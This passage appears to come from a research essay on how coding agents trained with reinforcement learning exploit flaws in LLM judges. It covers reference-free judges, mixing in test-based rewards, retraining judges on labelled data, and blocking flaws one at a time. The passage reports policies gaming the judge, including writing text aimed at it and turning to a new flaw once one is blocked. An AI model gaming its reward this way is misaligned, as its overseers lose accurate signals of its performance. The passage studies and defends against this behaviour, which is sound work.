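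A widening gap would be a good reason to stop and inspect the patches, but it wouldn't prove exploitation, because reference-free judges also accept more failed patches from stronger agents that never trained against them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that researchers usually have to infer exploitation from separate evaluations, because they don't know the true reward for each attempt. Stopping training when true success starts to fall avoids a collapse but doesn't fix the judge's flaw.

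**Mixing in reliable rewards** can prevent a collapse, and the amount needed may be small. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the problems kept training stable. Shum and colleagues' combined reward offers similar protection for coding agents, because fooling the judge cannot make up for failing the tests.

That guarantee applies only to issues with tests. A developer could train an agent on a mix of tested issues from public projects and untested private ones, and the agent would then lose reward on the tested issues if it habitually wrote text aimed at the judge. Nobody seems to have checked whether this also protects the untested issues. It might not if the judge has flaws that appear only in private code, such as mistakes about an unfamiliar internal library.

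*Cooper* provides strong evidence for retraining the judge, but its method depends on reliable labels. At each step, fixed rules identified a correct answer, and a model turned it into a wrong one. The judge then learned to score the correct answer higher. The rules were suitable because 96% of the answers they accepted were correct, although they missed more than a third of correct answers.

Patches without tests have no equivalent of those rules. The reference patch is one known correct example, and a model could make incorrect ones by introducing faults into copies of it. But if every correct example is the reference itself, the judge may learn to reward resemblance to it, which would encourage copying and penalise independent fixes. Retraining also needs enough examples, because in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge revised on a small set seemed much better on that set than it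 was in general.

Correcting flaws one at a time delays exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the first flaw the policy had exploited. The policy exploited a different flaw instead, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.
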